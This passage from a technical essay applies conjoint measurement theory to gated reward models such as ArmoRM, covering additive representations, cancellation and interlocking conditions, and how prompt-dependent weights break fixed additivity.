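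and likewise for brevity. In the example, a 3,000-word timeline with 50 right dates loses to the 2,400-word one with 50, and a 3,000-word timeline with 86 beats it, so some number in between must produce an exact tie. If 59 lost and 60 won, the condition would fail, because there is no number of right dates between them. The condition is "restricted" because it applies only when the target lies between two available responses. It does not require that enough brevity could make up for any error, however serious.

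Finally, the Archimedean condition ensures that steps of a fixed size eventually cover any distance. In a standard sequence, $(a_k, t) \sim (a_{k+1}, s)$ for every $k$, where $t$ and $s$ are not equally good. The condition requires the sequence to be finite if all the levels $a_k$ lie strictly between two other levels. A physician might trade minor slips against length but consider a missed emergency worse than any number of minor slips. If answers could contain unlimited slips, a standard sequence could run through more and more of them without ever reaching the missed emergency, which would violate the condition. Real answers can contain only a limited number of slips, so the sequence ends. A finite set of comparisons can't refute the condition either, because it can only show finitely many steps.

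### The theorem and its uniqueness part

Suppose that restricted solvability holds on both attributes and that both matter, meaning that changing either one alone can make a response better. Then the order has an additive representation if and only if it is a weak order that satisfies independence, double cancellation and the Archimedean condition. Bouyssou and Pirlot state the theorem with the Thomsen condition in place of double cancellation, which is enough here because solvability provides the necessary ties.

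An additive representation implies the weak order, independence, double cancellation and the Archimedean condition, so a violation of any of them rules it out. The representation does not imply solvability, because a judge who adds up values perfectly may still have no exact ties among the available responses.

The second part of the theorem concerns uniqueness. If $f_1, f_2$ and $f_1', f_2'$ both represent the order, there are numbers $\alpha > 0$, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ such that

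$$f_1' = \alpha f_1 + \gamma_1 \quad\text{and}\quad f_2' = \alpha f_2 + \gamma_2.$$

Each attribute has its own arbitrary zero, but the two share a unit. In the timeline example, we could assign 0 to both 50 right dates and 3,000 words, and use the ruler as the unit. Those choices fixed the values at all the other marks. Finer rulers would also fix the levels between the marks, since solvability guarantees the necessary ties and the Archimedean condition ensures that the steps reach every level.

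Each function is therefore an interval scale, and the shared unit also makes differences comparable between attributes. Going from 50 to 72 right dates is worth twice as much as cutting 3,000 words to 2,400, whatever zeros and unit we choose. Doubling only the correctness values would break this relation, because $(60, 3000)$ would then total 2 and $(50, 2400)$ would total 1, although they tie.

A weight means nothing until we fix the score's unit, so the order does not determine a weight for correctness on its own. Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore call it a mistake to ask people which attribute is "more important". A judge can meaningfully say how many correct dates a particular saving in words is worth, and importance has meaning only in such trade-offs.

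Calling the steps equal also involves a convention. Multiplying $e^{f_1}$ by $e^{f_2}$ gives the same order as adding $f_1$ and $f_2$, so we cannot tell from the order whether correctness and brevity add or multiply. If they multiply, standard sequences have equal ratios instead of equal differences. Either way, the same step in brevity matches every step in the sequence, which is a fact about the judge. Conjoint measurement therefore does not require a reward model's own numbers to be additive. If the reward were $e^{f_1 + f_2}$, we could still recover $f_1$ and $f_2$ from the ranking.

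Debreu's theorem assumes continuity, while Luce and Tukey's assumes solvability. Continuity here requires the levels of each attribute to form an unbroken continuum. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalized Debreu's theorem but argued for the approach based on solvability. One advantage of solvability is that it can hold when attribute levels come in separate steps, provided the steps are equally large in value.

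### Three or more attributes

With at least three attributes that matter, the theorem no longer needs double cancellation as a separate condition. Instead, independence must now hold for every subset of attributes, meaning that the order of levels on any group of attributes must not depend on the fixed levels of the others.

This is much stronger than independence for each attribute alone. Suppose timelines also differ in layout, which is either dense or clear. A judge might always prefer more correct dates, fewer words and a clear layout, so each attribute is independent on its own. But if length is more tiresome in a dense layout, cutting 600 words might make up for ten wrong dates there and only four in a clear one. The trade-off between correctness and brevity then depends on layout, so independence fails for that pair.

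When independence does hold for every pair, the third attribute makes it possible to derive the tie that double cancellation had to supply. Suppose that, in the dense layout, all the earlier ties hold and that changing to a clear layout is worth exactly one unit. The change then ties with the saving from 3,000 to 2,400 words, and with the step from 50 to 60 right dates. It follows that

$$(72,\ 2400,\ \text{dense}) \sim (72,\ 3000,\ \text{clear}) \sim (60,\ 2400,\ \text{clear}),$$

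$$(60,\ 2000,\ \text{dense}) \sim (50,\ 2000,\ \text{clear}) \sim (60,\ 2400,\ \text{clear}).$$

In the top line, we first accept 600 more words in return for a clear layout. We can do this at 72 right dates because independence holds for brevity and layout together. We then use the known tie between $(72, 3000)$ and $(60, 2400)$, which must also hold in the clear layout. In the bottom line, we first give up ten right dates for a clear layout, then use the tie between $(50, 2000)$ and $(60, 2400)$. Both lines end at the same profile, so $(72, 2400)$ and $(60, 2000)$ tie in the dense layout. With only two attributes, there is no third attribute to hold one unit while we make the other exchange.

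Independence has to hold for every subset of the attributes, and ArmoRM's 19 attributes have 524,286 subsets, not counting the empty set and the full set. However, Bouyssou and Pirlot note that if the levels are rich enough, independence for some subsets implies it for the others, so it isn't necessary to test them all.

### When only some responses exist

Real responses rarely meet the theorem's assumptions. A developer has a finite number of responses, perhaps with ratings from 1 to 5, so exact ties between different profiles are rare. The theorem also assumes that every combination of attribute levels is available, but some may be missing when attributes are correlated. For example, no timeline can give 100 correct dates in 90 words. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that such theorems are hard to obtain when some combinations are missing.

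For a finite stock, more cancellation conditions can replace solvability. Call a list of $m$ comparisons $x^j \succsim y^j$ balanced if each level of each attribute occurs equally often on the left and on the right. In an additive representation, the two sides of a balanced list have the same total value, so none of its comparisons can be strict. Independence is the case of two comparisons, and double cancellation is a case of three. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the general result that a finite stock has an additive representation if and only if the judge can compare every pair and no balanced list of any length contains a strict comparison. This holds however many combinations the stock lacks, so it also covers correlated attributes.

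If we treat the value of each level as an unknown, each comparison becomes a linear equation or inequality. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, then either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist, without going through the lists one by one.

The cancellation conditions are hard to simplify. Checking lists up to some finite length is enough for a stock of a given size, but no length is enough for every size, because some larger stock will pass every list up to that length and fail a longer one. *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement* (2023) takes up the long-open problem of finding the simplest sufficient set of conditions. It doesn't generally help if only one attribute varies finely, as when length changes word by word but errors come in a few whole numbers. *Two Factor Conjoint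 Measurement With One Solvable Component* proves that cancellation conditions of every order are then needed in general, except in a special case where independence alone is enough.

Passing all the conditions guarantees that some additive representation exists for this stock, but it may not determine the intervals. Suppose that answers have zero, one or two errors and are short or long, and that the judge ranks them as follows:

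$$(0,\text{short}) \succ (1,\text{short}) \succ (0,\text{long}) \succ (2,\text{short}) \succ (1,\text{long}) \succ (2,\text{long}).$$

This is Bouyssou and Pirlot's example with the levels renamed, and both of their sets of values reproduce it:

| | No error | One error | Two errors | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Second set | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

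In the first set, the first error lowers the score by 2 points and the second by 1. In the second set, the first error lowers it by 1 and the second by 2. The order therefore doesn't settle which error does more harm, and no change of zero or unit turns one set into the other. But in any additive representation of this order, going from long to short is worth more than half the difference in value between zero and two errors, and less than all of it.

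Additional levels narrow the possibilities. Suppose we add answers of medium length and find that $(1,\text{short}) \succ (0,\text{medium})$ and $(1,\text{medium}) \succ (2,\text{short})$. The gain from going from medium to short is then larger than the loss from the first error and smaller than the loss from the second, so the second error does more harm. The step from medium to short works like the ruler in a standard sequence, except that it gives inequalities instead of equations. With many closely spaced levels, such inequalities can confine each value to a narrow range, which makes the scale approximately unique.

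A finite scale can even be exactly unique if there are enough ties. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* relates uniqueness to the number of linearly independent equations, meaning equations none of which follows from the others. The timeline example has four levels of correctness and three of brevity, which makes seven values. Two zeros and a unit can be chosen freely, leaving four values to fix, and by the paper's criterion this takes four independent equations. The construction used four ties, three to mark off correctness and one to extend brevity.

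Correlation between attributes makes the scales less determinate because it removes comparisons in which the judge must trade one attribute for another. If the more correct of two responses is always the briefer one too, and the judge always prefers it, any increasing functions of correctness and brevity represent the order, so the scales are only ordinal. The conditions also rule out no ranking if no two responses share a level on any attribute, because we can then reproduce any ranking by choosing the correctness values and setting every brevity value to zero. Responses sampled from a language model and scored to several decimal places come close to this case. An experimenter can avoid it by writing responses that repeat the same levels in different combinations.

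## What is lost when the weights depend on the prompt

For any one prompt, a gated reward model is an ordinary weighted sum. If we describe each response by the scores the model gives it, the functions $f_i = g_i(p)\,r_i$ are an additive representation of the model's ordering of responses to prompt $p$. Independence and double cancellation therefore hold for each prompt separately, and problems arise only when we consider more than one prompt.

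### Two profiles that change places

Suppose a model scores correctness and brevity from 0 to 1. Prompt $p$ asks how the sale of a house is taxed, and the gate gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2. Prompt $q$ asks for a one-line reminder of what capital gains tax is, and the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. An accurate but long answer has the profile $A = (0.9, 0.2)$, and a short one with some mistakes has $B = (0.6, 0.8)$.

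| Profile | Reward on $p$ | Reward on $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A = (0.9, 0.2)$ | 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76 | 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 |
| $B = (0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64 | 0.24 + 0.48 = 0.72 |

Profile $A$ beats profile $B$ on prompt $p$ and loses to it on prompt $q$. A function $F$ of the profile alone that ordered them correctly on both prompts would need both $F(A) > F(B)$ and $F(B) > F(A)$, which is impossible. This proof doesn't assume that $F$ is additive, so it rules out products, thresholds and neural networks as well as sums. Fixed additivity fails because there is no single order of profiles to represent.

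The argument requires only that two responses to $p$ have profiles $A$ and $B$ and that two responses to $q$ have the same profiles. The texts can differ, so the argument still holds if a real model scores the same text differently under the two prompts. Exact matches are rare when scores run to several decimals, but near matches are enough if $F$ must increase with both scores. Suppose two responses to $q$ have profiles $A' = (0.92, 0.25)$ and $B' = (0.58, 0.78)$. $A'$ is higher than $A$ on both attributes and $B'$ is lower than $B$ on both, so any increasing $F$ that ranks $A$ above $B$ must rank $A'$ above $B'$. On $q$, however, $B'$ gets the higher reward, 0.70 to 0.52.

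The same thing happens when weights vary between users instead of prompts. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic population in which users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of response pairs. A single linear reward for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, barely better than chance, whereas a reward fitted to each user predicted 91%. On two real datasets, giving each user separate weights brought no reliable gain, so varying the weights doesn't always help. It evidently does for ArmoRM, since the gate made the model more accurate.

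### How different the weights must be

Moving from $A$ to $B$ gives up 0.3 of correctness and gains 0.6 of brevity, which is two points of brevity for each point of correctness. On $p$, a point of correctness is worth $0.8/0.2 = 4$ points of brevity, so the exchange is a bad one. On $q$, it is worth only $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$ of a point, so the exchange is a good one. In general, if $B$ has $x$ less correctness than $A$ and $y$ more brevity, $A$ wins on $p$ and loses on $q$ exactly when

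$$\frac{g_1(p)}{g_2(p)} > \frac{y}{x} > \frac{g_1(q)}{g_2(q)}.$$

A reversal therefore requires different weight ratios and a pair of profiles whose exchange rate falls between them. If the weights on $q$ were 0.75 and 0.25, a ratio of 3, $A$ and $B$ would keep their order, but a pair that exchanged 0.1 of correctness for 0.35 of brevity would still reverse. If every score were also limited to 0, 0.5 or 1, the only possible exchange rates would be ½, 1 and 2, so no pair could reverse. Both prompts would then rank the available profiles identically, and fixed additivity would hold for them despite the different weights.

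With more attributes, two prompts can order profiles differently if even one pair of weights has a different ratio, because two profiles can differ on those attributes alone. If the profiles are varied enough, the orders agree only when one prompt's weights are proportional to the other's. ArmoRM's weights sum to 1, so proportional weights must be equal. The one exception is the weight on corrected verbosity, which doesn't affect the order if $\lambda_v = 1$.

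In the example, averaging the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 gives the wrong order on $p$, with $B$ ahead by 0.68 to 0.62. Equal weights, the default for ArmoRM in Nadaf's library, would also put $B$ ahead, by 0.70 to 0.55. That default may explain why Nadaf found ArmoRM's reward direction only weakly aligned with directions for concepts such as agreement and helpfulness. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was at most 0.08, compared with 0.34 for a single-score model.

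### The prompt as a further factor

When a circumstance changes the order, conjoint measurement can treat it as another factor. Instead of pairs of correctness and brevity, we then order triples $(p, c, s)$, where $c$ is the correctness score and $s$ the brevity score, by their reward

$$R = g_1(p)\,c + g_2(p)\,s.$$

In *Investigation of an Error Theory for Conjoint Measurement Methodology*, Nygren (1983) distinguishes simple independence, which concerns the levels of one factor, from joint independence, which concerns combinations of two.

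Correctness and brevity both have simple independence here. Their weights are positive, so more of either raises the reward on every prompt. The reversal of $A$ and $B$ shows, however, that they are not jointly independent of the prompt. The other two pairs fail as well:

| Held equal in both responses | Varied | Reward on $p$ | Reward on $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness 0.5 | Brevity 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
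| Correctness 0.5 | Brevity 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Brevity 0.5 | Correctness 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Brevity 0.5 | Correctness 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In each pair of rows, changing the varied score reverses which prompt's response has the higher reward.

Simple independence requires strictly positive weights. The reward model for Turkish legal text in *Mecellem Models* (2026) applies the gated formula to five qualities of legal writing, but only the most relevant ones contribute on a given prompt. An attribute can therefore affect the reward on one prompt and have zero weight on another, so even simple independence fails. In ArmoRM, the coefficient on the original verbosity score could even change sign with the prompt, unless $\lambda_v = 1$.

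Decision theorists cover such cases with a generalized additive model, which sums functions of possibly overlapping groups of attributes. The gated formula has this form, with one group containing the prompt and correctness and another containing the prompt and brevity. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) notes that such a model can violate simple independence. In its example, whether a diner prefers red or white wine depends on the main course. A gate with positive weights causes a milder dependence, because correctness is always desirable and only its value relative to brevity changes.

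Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, identify the kind of independence that corresponds to this formula. They call two attributes conditionally additively independent if they are additively independent whenever a third factor is held fixed, and prove that this is equivalent to a utility of the form

$$u = f_1(c, p) + f_2(s, p).$$

They define it through preferences between gambles, which ordinary comparisons of responses do not provide. Their form is also broader than the gated formula, because the function for correctness can change shape from prompt to prompt, whereas a gate can only stretch or shrink it.

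### Why the simple polynomial rules do not fit

Conjoint theory also covers rules that involve multiplication. For three factors, the simple polynomial rules are $X+Y+Z$, $XYZ$, $X(Y+Z)$ and $X+YZ$, where each letter stands for one factor's scale. Each factor appears exactly once in each rule, but the prompt appears twice in the gated formula, through two different weights.

Rewriting the formula cannot remove this obstacle. With positive scale values, each of the four rules has at least one pair of factors that is jointly independent of the third. For instance, $Y$ and $Z$ are jointly independent of $X$ in both $X(Y+Z)$ and $X+YZ$. The gated reward has no such pair. Allowing negative scale values doesn't help, because a negative multiplier would reverse the whole order of the other two factors, whereas a change of prompt reverses only some comparisons and more correctness is better under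 every prompt.

Tversky (1967), in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement*, allows more complicated polynomials, in which a factor can appear several times as long as it has only one scale. This covers a gate with two attributes whose weights sum to 1. If $t$ is the weight on correctness, then

$$R = tc + (1-t)s = s + tc - ts,$$

so a single number $t$ is enough to describe the prompt. ArmoRM's 19 weights have 18 degrees of freedom. A sufficiently complicated polynomial could still reproduce them from one number for any finite list of prompts, but it would merely encode the gate's output for each prompt in turn.

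Tversky also uses an example to show why one must vary every factor to tell such rules apart. In Clark Hull's theory of behaviour, performance is the product of learning, drive and incentive, while in Kenneth Spence's it is learning multiplied by the sum of drive and incentive. If any one factor is held fixed, the two theories predict the same orders. Similarly, a gated model and one with fixed weights can agree completely on one prompt and disagree on another.

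### A family of orders

The two responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the choices reveal a separate order for each prompt, not a single order of all the triples. So far, however, we have treated rewards on different prompts as comparable.

Only one of the three failures of joint independence, the reversal of $A$ and $B$, appears in data made up of choices between responses to the same prompt. The other two depend on comparing rewards across prompts. Adding 1 to every reward on $q$ removes both of them but does not affect any choice between responses to the same prompt.

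Without comparisons across prompts, a two-attribute gate can fit a simple polynomial rule after all. Dividing all the rewards on a prompt by its brevity weight preserves their order and gives

$$\frac{R}{g_2(p)} = s + \frac{g_1(p)}{g_2(p)}\,c.$$

This is the rule $X + YZ$, with the ratio of the weights as the prompt's scale. With three attributes, the division removes only one of the weights, so the prompt still appears in two terms. In any simple polynomial rule that is additive within each prompt, at least one pair of attributes has the same trade-off on every prompt. A gate that changes all three trade-offs therefore fits none of these rules, even if we only compare responses within prompts.

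The rule $X + YZ$ is easy to mistake for a plain sum when there are few levels. Nygren describes a study by Emery and Barron, who generated orders from known rules and then tried to identify the rule with the usual axiom tests. They correctly identified all 20 additive orders but none of the 36 generated by $X + YZ$, and they classified 21 of those 36 as additive. Finding no axiom violations on a small set of profiles is therefore weak evidence that the weights are fixed.

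Sun and colleagues want raters to compare responses across prompts, mainly because they expect the labels to be more accurate. Two responses to the same prompt are often close in quality, and raters make more mistakes on close pairs. In one of their worked examples, raters judge only about 67% of same-prompt pairs correctly. Responses to different prompts differ more on average, so they should be easier to rank. Such comparisons would also expose the hidden failures of independence, though it isn't obvious what a rater would mean by ranking a tax explanation above a poem.

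### Calling the weighted score the attribute

One could object that additivity is easy to restore by defining new attributes $h_i(p,y) = g_i(p)\,r_i(p,y)$. The reward is then $h_1 + h_2$ on every prompt. Profile $A$ becomes $(0.72, 0.04)$ on $p$ and $(0.36, 0.12)$ on $q$, so the two prompts no longer share it and the reversal is no longer a contradiction.

This keeps the sum but gives up the fixed scale. A weighted correctness of 0.36 corresponds to an original score of 0.45 on $p$ and 0.9 on $q$, and a rise of 0.1 corresponds to a rise of 0.125 in the original score on $p$ and 0.25 on $q$. Fixed additivity requires one representation in the same attribute levels for every prompt, but here the levels have changed.

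If attributes may depend on the prompt in any way, additivity becomes trivial. We could call the whole reward "correctness", set every other attribute to zero, and make any reward model additive. The weighted scores $h_i$ are less arbitrary, because on each prompt $h_i$ is a fixed multiple of $r_i$. But stating that restriction requires the original scores and the varying weights, which the new attributes were supposed to replace.

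Weighted scores are still useful for explaining individual decisions. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) study gated models with 20 scores that are learned from preference pairs alone and not named in advance. To find out what a score does, they look at the response pairs with the largest contribution contrast, which is the weight multiplied by the difference in score. The score and the full model favoured the same response in about 93% of the Reddit pairs selected this way, compared with 86% of those selected by score difference alone and 78% of those selected by weight alone. Part of this advantage is arithmetic, because a large contribution moves the total in its own direction. They had also trained the model to make these contributions distinct.

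In the tax example, correctness contributes $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ to $A$'s lead on $p$, and brevity contributes $0.2 \times (-0.6) = -0.12$. On $q$, the contributions are 0.12 and −0.36. These contributions explain both results. $A$'s lead over $B$ in correctness is 0.3 on both prompts, but it has half as much effect on the reward on $q$ as on $p$.

### Remixing the scores

There is a further difficulty even with a single prompt, because the formula doesn't determine which scores are the attributes. Write the scores as a column vector $r$ and the weights as a row vector $g$, and let $M$ be any invertible matrix. Then

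$$g\,r = (g M^{-1})(M r).$$

The mixed scores $Mr$ with the new weights $gM^{-1}$ give the same reward for every response. The same $M$ also works for every other prompt if the weights change accordingly. Here are three equivalent descriptions of the example:

| First score | Second score | Weights on $p$ | Weights on $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | $s$ | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| $c$ | $0.5c + 0.5s$ | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.2, 1.2 |
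| $1.5c - 0.5s$ | $1.5s - 0.5c$ | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.55 |

Eldagla and colleagues face the same ambiguity when they fit a set of shared reward directions and let each user weight them differently. Any invertible mixture of the directions fits the data equally well, so they interpret only each user's total direction and the population's, which mixing does not change. They attribute the ambiguity to dropping an earlier method's requirement that weights be non-negative and sum to 1.

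ArmoRM's softmax imposes this requirement, but the requirement excludes only some mixtures. It rules out the second row of the table, where one weight on $q$ is negative, but allows the third row, where both weights are positive and sum to 1 on both prompts. The new first weight is always $0.25 + 0.5\,g_1$, so it stays between 0.25 and 0.75 for any gate output.

Contribution contrasts are ambiguous in the same way. With the scores in the third row, $A$'s lead of 0.12 on $p$ splits into about 0.49 and −0.37 instead of 0.24 and −0.12. Wang, Mu and colleagues accordingly present their results as evidence of coherent behaviour, not as proof that they found the true components of people's preferences. In ArmoRM, the ratings that trained a score's readout link that score to the word "correctness". The preference pairs that trained the gate could not have established this link, because a gate with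 suitably adjusted weights would predict every choice equally well from the mixed scores.

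## What survives: common scales with changing exchange rates

A reversal between two prompts shows that no single order of profiles fits both, but each attribute may still have a single scale. In the tax example, only the exchange rate between correctness and brevity differed between the prompts. If people's preferences differ between prompts only in this way, each attribute has a common scale across prompts, and equal steps in correctness remain equal whatever the user asks.

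The gated formula assumes common attribute scales. A person may not have them, and a reward model may not either once we describe its responses by external features, such as the number of errors. Using a theorem from research on how people express preferences, we can determine whether two preference orders share their attribute scales from the orders alone.

### The contingent weighting model

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012, a reprint of their 1988 article) examines why people's preferences depend on the method of asking. In choice, a person picks one of two options. In matching, the person adjusts one value until the options are equally good, for example by stating what chance of winning 750 dollars is as attractive as 1 chance in 10 of winning 2,500. In the experiments, the two methods produced systematically different preference orders,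 although standard theory assumes that they reveal the same order, much as different ways of weighing two objects should agree on which is heavier.

The contingent weighting model explains this by keeping the attribute scales the same under every method and letting the weights differ. With prompts in place of methods, it becomes

$$(a,s) \succsim_p (b,t) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g_1(p)\,r_1(a) + g_2(p)\,r_2(s) \ge g_1(p)\,r_1(b) + g_2(p)\,r_2(t).$$

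Here $\succsim_p$ is the order on prompt $p$, both weights are positive, and $r_1(a)$ is the value of correctness level $a$ on a scale that does not depend on the prompt. A level can be any feature of a text that we can hold fixed while the prompt changes.

Tversky and colleagues compared methods of eliciting preferences and noted that their model could also be used to compare individuals. Applying it to prompts extends it further. The theorem still holds, because its proof uses only the two orders, regardless of where they come from. But a prompt may change more than the weights, so the experimental results do not carry over in the same way.

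Contingent weighting is weaker than fixed additivity, which also requires the same exchange rate on every prompt, but stronger than per-prompt additivity, which lets the scales change. Under per-prompt additivity, the first error in a response could do twice as much harm as the second on $p$ but half as much on $q$. Contingent weighting requires that ratio to be the same on every prompt, though errors may still matter more, relative to length, on some prompts than on others.

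### The interlocking condition

The judge of historical timelines treated the steps from 50 to 60, from 60 to 72 and from 72 to 86 right dates as equal, because each made up for using 3,000 words instead of 2,400. Let that be the order on $p$, and suppose that $q$ asks for a timeline to read on a phone, so that brevity counts for more. On $q$, going from 50 to 60 right dates might make up for only 200 extra words:

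$$(60,\ 3000) \sim_q (50,\ 2800).$$

If the two prompts share a scale for correctness, then on $q$, going from 60 to 72 correct dates must also make up for those 200 words, and so must going from 72 to 86. This would not hold if, say, the reader on the phone had no use for more than 60 correct dates.

The interlocking condition states this requirement for any levels:

$$\text{if } (a,t) \succsim_p (b,s),\quad (d,s) \succsim_p (c,t) \quad\text{and}\quad (b,u) \succsim_q (a,v), \quad\text{then } (d,u) \succsim_q (c,v),$$

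and likewise with the attributes exchanged.

By the two comparisons on $p$, going from $a$ to $b$ in correctness is worth at most as much as the brevity step from $s$ to $t$, and going from $c$ to $d$ is worth at least as much as that step. On $q$, going from $a$ to $b$ is worth at least as much as the brevity step from $u$ to $v$, so going from $c$ to $d$ must be as well. In the timeline example, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 50, 60, 60 and 72 right dates, $s$ and $u$ are 3,000 words, $t$ is 2,400 and $v$ is 2,800.

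The condition as written tests whether the prompts share a scale for correctness. It can hold even if the scale for brevity changes completely, so the version with the attributes exchanged is also needed, to test whether they share a scale for brevity.

Setting $a=b$, $s=t$ and $u=v$ gives a simpler requirement: if $(d,s) \succsim_p (c,s)$, then $(d,u) \succsim_q (c,u)$. A change in correctness that improves responses to one prompt therefore can't make responses to another prompt worse. The same requirement for verbosity would fail if verbosity's coefficient changed sign between prompts, as it might in ArmoRM.

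### Proof in both directions

By the theorem, if two orders each have an additive representation, they share their attribute scales and differ only in weights exactly when the interlocking condition holds.

Suppose first that common scales exist. The two comparisons on $p$ then mean that

$$
\begin{aligned}
g_1(p)\,r_1(a) + g_2(p)\,r_2(t) &\ge g_1(p)\,r_1(b) + g_2(p)\,r_2(s),\\
g_1(p)\,r_1(d) + g_2(p)\,r_2(s) &\ge g_1(p)\,r_1(c) + g_2(p)\,r_2(t).
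\end{aligned}
$$

When we add these inequalities, the brevity terms cancel. Dividing by $g_1(p)$ and rearranging gives

$$r_1(d) - r_1(c) \ge r_1(b) - r_1(a).$$

The weights for $p$ have disappeared, so we can use this inequality on $q$. There, the third comparison means that

$$g_1(q)\,[r_1(b) - r_1(a)] \ge g_2(q)\,[r_2(v) - r_2(u)].$$

Replacing $r_1(b) - r_1(a)$ with $r_1(d) - r_1(c)$ cannot lower the left side, so the inequality still holds, which means that $(d,u) \succsim_q (c,v)$. The same argument works with the attributes exchanged.

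For the converse, suppose that the interlocking condition holds, and let $f_1^p, f_2^p$ and $f_1^q, f_2^q$ be additive representations of the two orders. As in the theorem for a single order, the levels must be rich enough for the necessary ties to exist. Take a standard sequence of correctness levels on $p$, so that $(a_k, t) \sim_p (a_{k+1}, s)$ for every $k$. Its steps are equal on $p$, and we need to show that they are also equal on $q$.

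Suppose instead that on $q$ the step from $a_j$ to $a_{j+1}$ is worth more than the step from $a_k$ to $a_{k+1}$. If the ruler is fine enough, some brevity step from $u$ to $v$ is worth exactly as much as the larger of the two, which means that

$$(a_{j+1}, u) \sim_q (a_j, v).$$

Now apply the interlocking condition with $a = a_j$, $b = a_{j+1}$, $c = a_k$ and $d = a_{k+1}$. It gives

$$(a_{k+1}, u) \succsim_q (a_k, v),$$

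so the step from $a_k$ to $a_{k+1}$ is worth at least as much as the brevity step, and therefore at least as much as the step from $a_j$ to $a_{j+1}$. This contradicts the assumption.

If the marks have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on $p$, they therefore have the values 0, $\kappa_1$, $2\kappa_1$ and $3\kappa_1$ on $q$, with a suitable choice of zero. The number $\kappa_1$ is positive because correctness matters on both prompts and improvements on $p$ remain improvements on $q$. Finer rulers extend the result to the levels between the marks, and the version with the attributes exchanged does the same for brevity. So

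$$f_1^q = \kappa_1 f_1^p + \gamma_1 \quad\text{and}\quad f_2^q = \kappa_2 f_2^p + \gamma_2.$$

We can take $f_1^p$ and $f_2^p$ as the common scales. The weights are then 1 and 1 on $p$, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ on $q$.

With only a few responses, common scales still imply the interlocking condition, but the condition may no longer imply common scales, because the comparisons that would reveal a difference between the scales may be missing.

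### Which comparisons of weights have meaning

With common scales, ratios of differences on one attribute are the same on every prompt. In the tax example, going from 0.5 to 0.9 in correctness is worth twice as much as going from 0.7 to 0.9, on both $p$ and $q$.

Steps on different attributes also have a meaningful ratio, but it depends on the prompt. Profile $A$'s lead over $B$ in correctness is worth twice as much as $B$'s lead in brevity on $p$, and a third as much on $q$. The ratio is six times as large on $p$ as on $q$, and the weights give the same factor:

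$$\frac{g_1(p)/g_2(p)}{g_1(q)/g_2(q)} = \frac{0.8/0.2}{0.4/0.6} = 6.$$

The factor stays the same whatever units the scores have, as long as each score has the same unit on both prompts. Suppose we leave brevity alone and rescale correctness, adjusting its weight to keep the order of responses the same and then making the two weights sum to 1 again:

| Correctness scores | Correctness weight on $p$ | Correctness weight on $q$ | Exchange rate on $p$ | Exchange rate on $q$ | Factor |
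|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.0067 | 6 |
| Stretched so that 0.6 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 6 |

The exchange rate is the number of brevity points that one correctness point is worth. Both it and the weights change with the units, so a weight of 0.5 for safety doesn't mean that safety makes up half of what matters. If the safety scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the same preferences would give safety a weight of about 0.09.

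We also can't conclude from correctness having a weight of 0.8 on $p$ and 0.4 on $q$ that it matters twice as much on $p$. Changing the weights on $q$ from 0.4 and 0.6 to 4 and 6 would produce the same order but give correctness a larger weight on $q$ than on $p$. The orders determine only how much correctness matters relative to brevity on each prompt.

In a softmax gate, the exchange rate between two attributes is $e^{z_1 - z_2}$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the gate's raw outputs for those attributes. Changing the unit of correctness adds the same constant to $z_1$ on every prompt, and adding a constant to all the outputs on one prompt doesn't change the weights. Neither shift affects how much $z_1 - z_2$ changes between prompts, so that change keeps its meaning. Here it is $\ln 6$, or about 1.79.

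People who state weights directly tend to overlook that the weights depend on units. Decision analysts often rescale each attribute so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. An attribute should then get more weight when the options differ more widely on it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people's direct ratings of importance did not change with the range of the options' values. This supports Bouyssou and Pirlot's warning against asking people which attribute is more important.

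The factor of 6 describes the gate's weights on the model's own scores. The factor may differ if we measure correctness by the number of errors in the text, because the readouts process the prompt together with the response. Suppose an error lowers the correctness score twice as much on $q$ as on $p$. The exchange rate between errors and brevity then changes by a factor of 3, but the interlocking condition still holds because doubling only stretches the scale.

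ArmoRM's verbosity correction causes a similar discrepancy. In the example about picking locks, the exchange rate between correctness and length changes by a factor of only about 1.8 between $p$ and $q$, although the weights alone would give a factor of four. The weight on correctness is four times as large on $p$ as on $q$ and the weight on verbosity is the same, but the penalty on length is also more than twice as large on $p$.

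The factor also changes when the attributes are remixed. For the mixed scores $1.5c - 0.5s$ and $1.5s - 0.5c$, the weights are 0.65 and 0.35 on $p$ and 0.45 and 0.55 on $q$, which gives a factor of about 2.3 instead of 6. Both descriptions give every response the same reward, but changing one attribute while holding the other fixed means something different in each. An experimenter who varies errors and length separately in the texts fixes that meaning before measuring any exchange rate.

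### Weights that change with the method of asking

In one experiment, Tversky and colleagues asked people about two job candidates, one better on the main attribute and the other better on a less important one. When people chose directly, 65% favoured the candidate who was better on the main attribute. When they matched the candidates instead, their answers implied the same preference in only 34% of cases. The researchers concluded that the main attribute has more weight in choice than in matching, which psychologists call the prominence effect.

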